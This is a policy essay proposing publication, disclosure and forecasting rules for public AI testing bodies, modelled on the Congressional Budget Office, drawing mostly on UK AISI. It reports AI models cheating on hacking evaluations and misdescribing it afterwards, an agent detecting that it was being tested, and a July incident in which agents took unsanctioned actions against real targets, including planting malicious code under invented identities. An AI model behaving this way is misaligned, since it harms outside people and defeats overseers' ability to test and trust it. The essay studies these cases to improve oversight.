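CBO gives committees private estimates of their drafts and publishes a formal estimate once the bill advances. Testing an AI model before launch has a similar purpose. The developer gives testers an unfinished model, they find ways around its safeguards, and the developer fixes the safeguards before the model is released. If testers published every weakness they found in an unfinished model, companies would have good reason to refuse voluntary testing.

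The comparison fails in one respect, because an unintroduced bill costs nothing, while a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. UK AISI warned after its July incident that agents could cause harm in such internal settings too. Publishing only at launch would therefore miss the risk from internal use. The tester could instead publish a summary on launch day or 90 days after receiving the model, whichever comes first. If the model were still secret on day 90, the summary could withhold its name, as UK AISI did in 2024 when it identified models by colour.

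Testers could probably publish a summary by launch day, but not all their results. UK AISI has described three levels of testing as its ideal. Automated tests, including checks and reporting, take one to two weeks. If they raise concerns, tests with more human effort take another one to two weeks. The most thorough work, which can include experiments with human volunteers, takes several weeks more. The American framework's 30-day window leaves time for the first two levels. On launch day the tester could publish those results, list the tests still under way, and give a date for the rest.

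The Kimi K3 assessment shows that testers can work at this speed. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July, and the two governments' testers published their preliminary findings between those dates. The American centre had paused its public reports in June, but evidently made at least one exception, for a Chinese model. Officials who decide case by case whether to publish will always invite suspicion of favouritism, though one case doesn't prove it. Rules that set the publication date before anyone knows the results would leave officials less discretion.

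Some details need to stay secret. UK AISI aims to publish "a select portion" of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Those categories are so broad that a company could call almost any embarrassing result proprietary. A narrower exception would cover only details that would help someone cause serious harm, such as working attack code or a missing laboratory step.

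The tester would record each use of the exception in a public log. An entry might read: "Report 14, section 3. Method of defeating a safeguard. Withheld by the director on 2 March. Review due on 2 September." Readers could count the omissions, and a legislative committee could ask to see the text in private. Even a log entry can help an attacker by showing which model is worth trying, so the rules could let the tester delay an entry until the developer has repaired the fault, up to a fixed limit.

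CBO gives everyone a cost estimate at the same time. An AI tester would have to tell the developer first if it found a weakness the developer could fix. Software security researchers already tell a program's maker about a flaw before they tell the public, and in September 2025 UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored adapting that practice to AI safeguards. The developer would have time to fix the weakness but could not edit the findings.

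The timetable and the rules for choosing models and sharing results contain nothing dangerous. Yet Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House withheld even the measures it would use and the date when companies would start using its framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' fear that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Publishing the rules would at least let smaller companies prepare for the same process as large ones, though the large companies would keep some advantages.

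### Why openness about methods costs more

A reader of CBO's "Basis of Estimate" can replace its take-up rate with another and recalculate the cost. An AI testing body could do the equivalent by publishing a test's questions, answers and scoring rules so that anyone could rerun it. But publishing them can spoil the test through contamination, which happens when test questions enter a model's training data.

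Publishing test questions can change a model's score without changing its underlying ability. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions on a 100-question test. If the tester publishes 30 questions and they end up in the developer's training data with their answers, the model gets all 30 right and 60 percent of the other 70, for a score of 72. A developer who wanted the model to look harmless could instead train it to refuse the 30 published questions, which would lower the score to 42.

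The score on the 70 secret questions is still accurate, since the model gets 42 of them right, or 60 percent, every time. A large gap between the scores on the published and secret questions is also a sign of contamination. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent this kind of manipulation. But the questions can leak during testing, because they often pass through the developer's own computers. UK AISI therefore wants "non-logging guarantees", which are promises by developers not to record the questions. A tester would find it hard to verify such a promise from outside.

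Publication can also spread dangerous knowledge. An outsider needs the correct plan to check a test of laboratory planning, but publishing that plan would also help someone who wants to carry it out. The safe amount of detail may shrink as models improve. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information in the papers describing them. If they can, restricting access to a tool gives less protection once its paper is published.

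Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would give falsely reassuring results, and published descriptions of tests could make them easier to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

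Cheating usually pushes results the other way, making a model look more capable than it is. In UK AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model analysed in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* broke the rules in some attempts. Some searched the internet for a solution, and others attacked the testing software. When UK AISI asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them is not a reliable check. Staff read the transcripts of every capability test the institute publishes to make sure cheating has not inflated the result. Testers may not have time for this just before a launch.

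These problems justify keeping some questions secret, but testers can still publish a good deal about their methods:

- The protocol. UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its conclusions before it receives a model. It calls this preregistration. A tester could publish the plan at that point, or publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. When the plan later becomes public, anyone can confirm that the testers did not rewrite it after seeing the results.
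- The software. UK AISI has released Inspect, the program that runs its tests, and tools for reading through what an agent did. Outsiders can use them with their own questions.
- The conditions. UK AISI found that allowing agents more computing power changed both their measured abilities and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A score without the computing limit is therefore hard to interpret.
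- Old questions. A tester can publish them after writing replacements, much as exam boards release past papers.

None of this lets outsiders check the secret part. The tester could give a few reviewers access to everything and let them publish their opinion on whether the evidence supports the public summary. UK AISI plans something similar for its July incident, with a review by METR, a nonprofit that also tests advanced models, though the two were still working out the scope when the institute announced the review. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for AI companies, so CBO's practice of naming its advisers and considering their financial interests would be worth copying. The public would still have to trust the reviewers because it couldn't check any of the secret evidence itself, as it can check some of the arithmetic in a CBO estimate.

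### A record of dated predictions

CBO compares its old projections with what happened and publishes the errors. UK AISI has done this informally with its estimates of hacking ability, which it measures by the length of the tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, as the institute reported in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

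The revision was large. A length that doubles every eight months grows 2.8 times in a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. UK AISI deserves credit for printing the old figure beside the new one. But the old figure described past progress, and UK AISI had not said what result would prove it wrong, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

A tester could also copy CBO's habit of sorting revisions by cause, separating changes due to new models, changes due to new testing methods, and corrections of mistakes. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI put leading downloadable models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months in its earlier measurement. The two figures cover different generations of models, so the narrower gap may reflect progress by developers and doesn't imply that the first measurement was wrong.

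To build a proper record, the tester would publish predictions with a date, a probability and a clear test of whether each one came true. The usual way to grade them is the Brier score. For each prediction, write the probability as a number p between 0 and 1, and set o to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For n predictions:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who gives every event a 50 percent chance scores 0.25. Here are four invented predictions for the end of 2027.

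| Prediction | Probability (p) | Happened? (o) | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model completes a set 32-step simulated attack in at least 9 of 10 attempts | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| A downloadable model does the same | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |
| Novices with a named model do better on a set laboratory-planning task than novices with internet search | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| Testers get past the safeguards of every new model they examine | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
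| Average | | | 0.125 |

The tester's score is 0.125, half the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50 percent every time. Most of the error comes from the second prediction. If the tester had given it a probability of 0.95, its squared error would have been 0.9025 and the average would have risen to about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent throughout.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose the tester believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. If it says 70 percent, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it exaggerates to 90 percent to sound more alarming, its expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. Understating the danger would also worsen its expected score, which matters for a body that may face pressure to reassure people.

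Four predictions are far too few to judge a tester by. A tester could also improve its score by predicting things that are nearly certain, so an outside panel should choose the questions. It would help if independent forecasters answered the same questions, just as private economists forecast the same measures as CBO. Comparing their scores with the tester's could then show whether a poor score came from bad forecasting or a year that was hard to predict.

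Even after many years, an AI testing body's predictions would be harder to check than CBO's. CBO's revenue forecasts can be compared with the revenue the Treasury reports each year, but nobody keeps a complete count of the harm people do with AI models. Attackers hide their methods, and victims may never learn which model the attackers used. It is also hard to tell whether an attacker would have succeeded without the model. Even a correct warning can look wrong later if it leads the developer to strengthen safeguards and prevent the harm.

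Laboratory results are easier to check but less informative about the real world. One recent model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. UK AISI cautioned that its evidence did not show how models would perform against well-defended company systems.

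A tester can also keep a record of its own mistakes, and UK AISI's account of the July incident sets a high standard. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to push for its acceptance. The person in charge refused it, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

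UK AISI accepted some of the blame for the models' behaviour. It admitted that staff had set up some tasks incorrectly, so that they falsely appeared to have no legitimate solution. Staff had also left internet access open as models grew more capable, and had no system monitoring the runs for this kind of behaviour. Some of the evidence was already visible on GitHub, so complete secrecy would have been difficult, but the institute published much more than outsiders could have found.

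Disclosure doesn't guarantee that an organisation learns quickly. On 21 July, a week before staff discovered the incident, UK AISI described an earlier test in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. The institute had strengthened those systems but still allowed open internet access in the later test. In October it published an update on its security changes and a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Follow-up reports like these let readers see whether an organisation has made the repairs it promised.

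### Who would have to use the findings

Candid reports do not guarantee a tester influence. No one depends on UK AISI's findings the way the Budget Committee chairs depend on CBO's estimates. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how companies use the results to strengthen safeguards and decide how to deploy models, but companies are free to ignore them.

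Government purchasing looks like the most practical place for a rule. A law could forbid departments to buy an AI model until the official in charge of the contract has received a current test report and replied to it in writing. The official could still buy a model with serious faults, but only after explaining why. Departments that wanted new models would then need the testing body to have enough staff to finish its reports, and developers would have to give it access to their models to win government contracts.

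The Pentagon's test office shows the risk of this design, because it belongs to the department that buys the weapons. An AI tester would be safer outside the departments that do most of the buying. It would also need a way to avoid a backlog like CBO's, because officials waiting months for a report would soon demand exemptions. Models change often, so the law would have to specify which changes require a new test. UK AISI's suggestions include major updates, new tools such as web search, and extra training for a particular field.

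A purchasing rule would not reach a company that doesn't want to sell to the government. It would keep a downloadable Chinese model out of federal offices, for instance, but do little else about it. Private audits could cover more of the industry's work. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors had to compare a company's safety claims with public test results, a testing body would have to produce those results. But Illinois can't order a federal centre to test or publish anything, so its auditors would depend on whatever the federal government chose to release.

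The White House has promised audits sooner, under an accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal safety controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. It creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported.

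In December the six companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

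An auditor chosen by a company has a reason to keep that company happy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the accord a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI audits, so it could gain from stricter rules, but her question is a good one. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, similarly objected in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they select. It proposed an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

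A public testing body could do part of that job. It could supply auditors with secret test questions, repeat a sample of their work, and publish how often its results differed from theirs. Careful auditors would benefit from a reference that their clients could not influence, and might defend the tester as the Budget Committee chairs defend CBO. Because careless auditors would prefer an easier comparison, the arrangement would be much stronger if a law required auditors to use the tester's work, which the accord does not do.

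All these proposals depend on access to models, and developers still grant most of it voluntarily. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The terms of an agreement affect how thorough the testing can be. UK AISI wants several things that customers who buy a released model normally don't get: a version of each model without its usual refusals, the ability to switch other safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's engineers.

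A company could punish an unwelcome report by cooperating less next time. UK AISI has so far published some unwelcome reports. It named Anthropic's model as the source of most of the harmful actions in July, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Both companies were working with the institute on its investigation of the July incident. That is encouraging, but both benefit from being seen to cooperate, and their interests could change.

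Testers can state in every report what access the developer allowed, so that readers can see when a developer quietly reduces it. UK AISI did this in its study of cheating, explaining that it left two OpenAI models out of one comparison because it could not see their full reasoning. A report could also list how many days testers had, which safeguards they could switch off, and which requests the company refused. If a company refused access altogether, the tester could publish "not tested" beside the model's name, and a purchasing law could require officials to explain why they bought it anyway.
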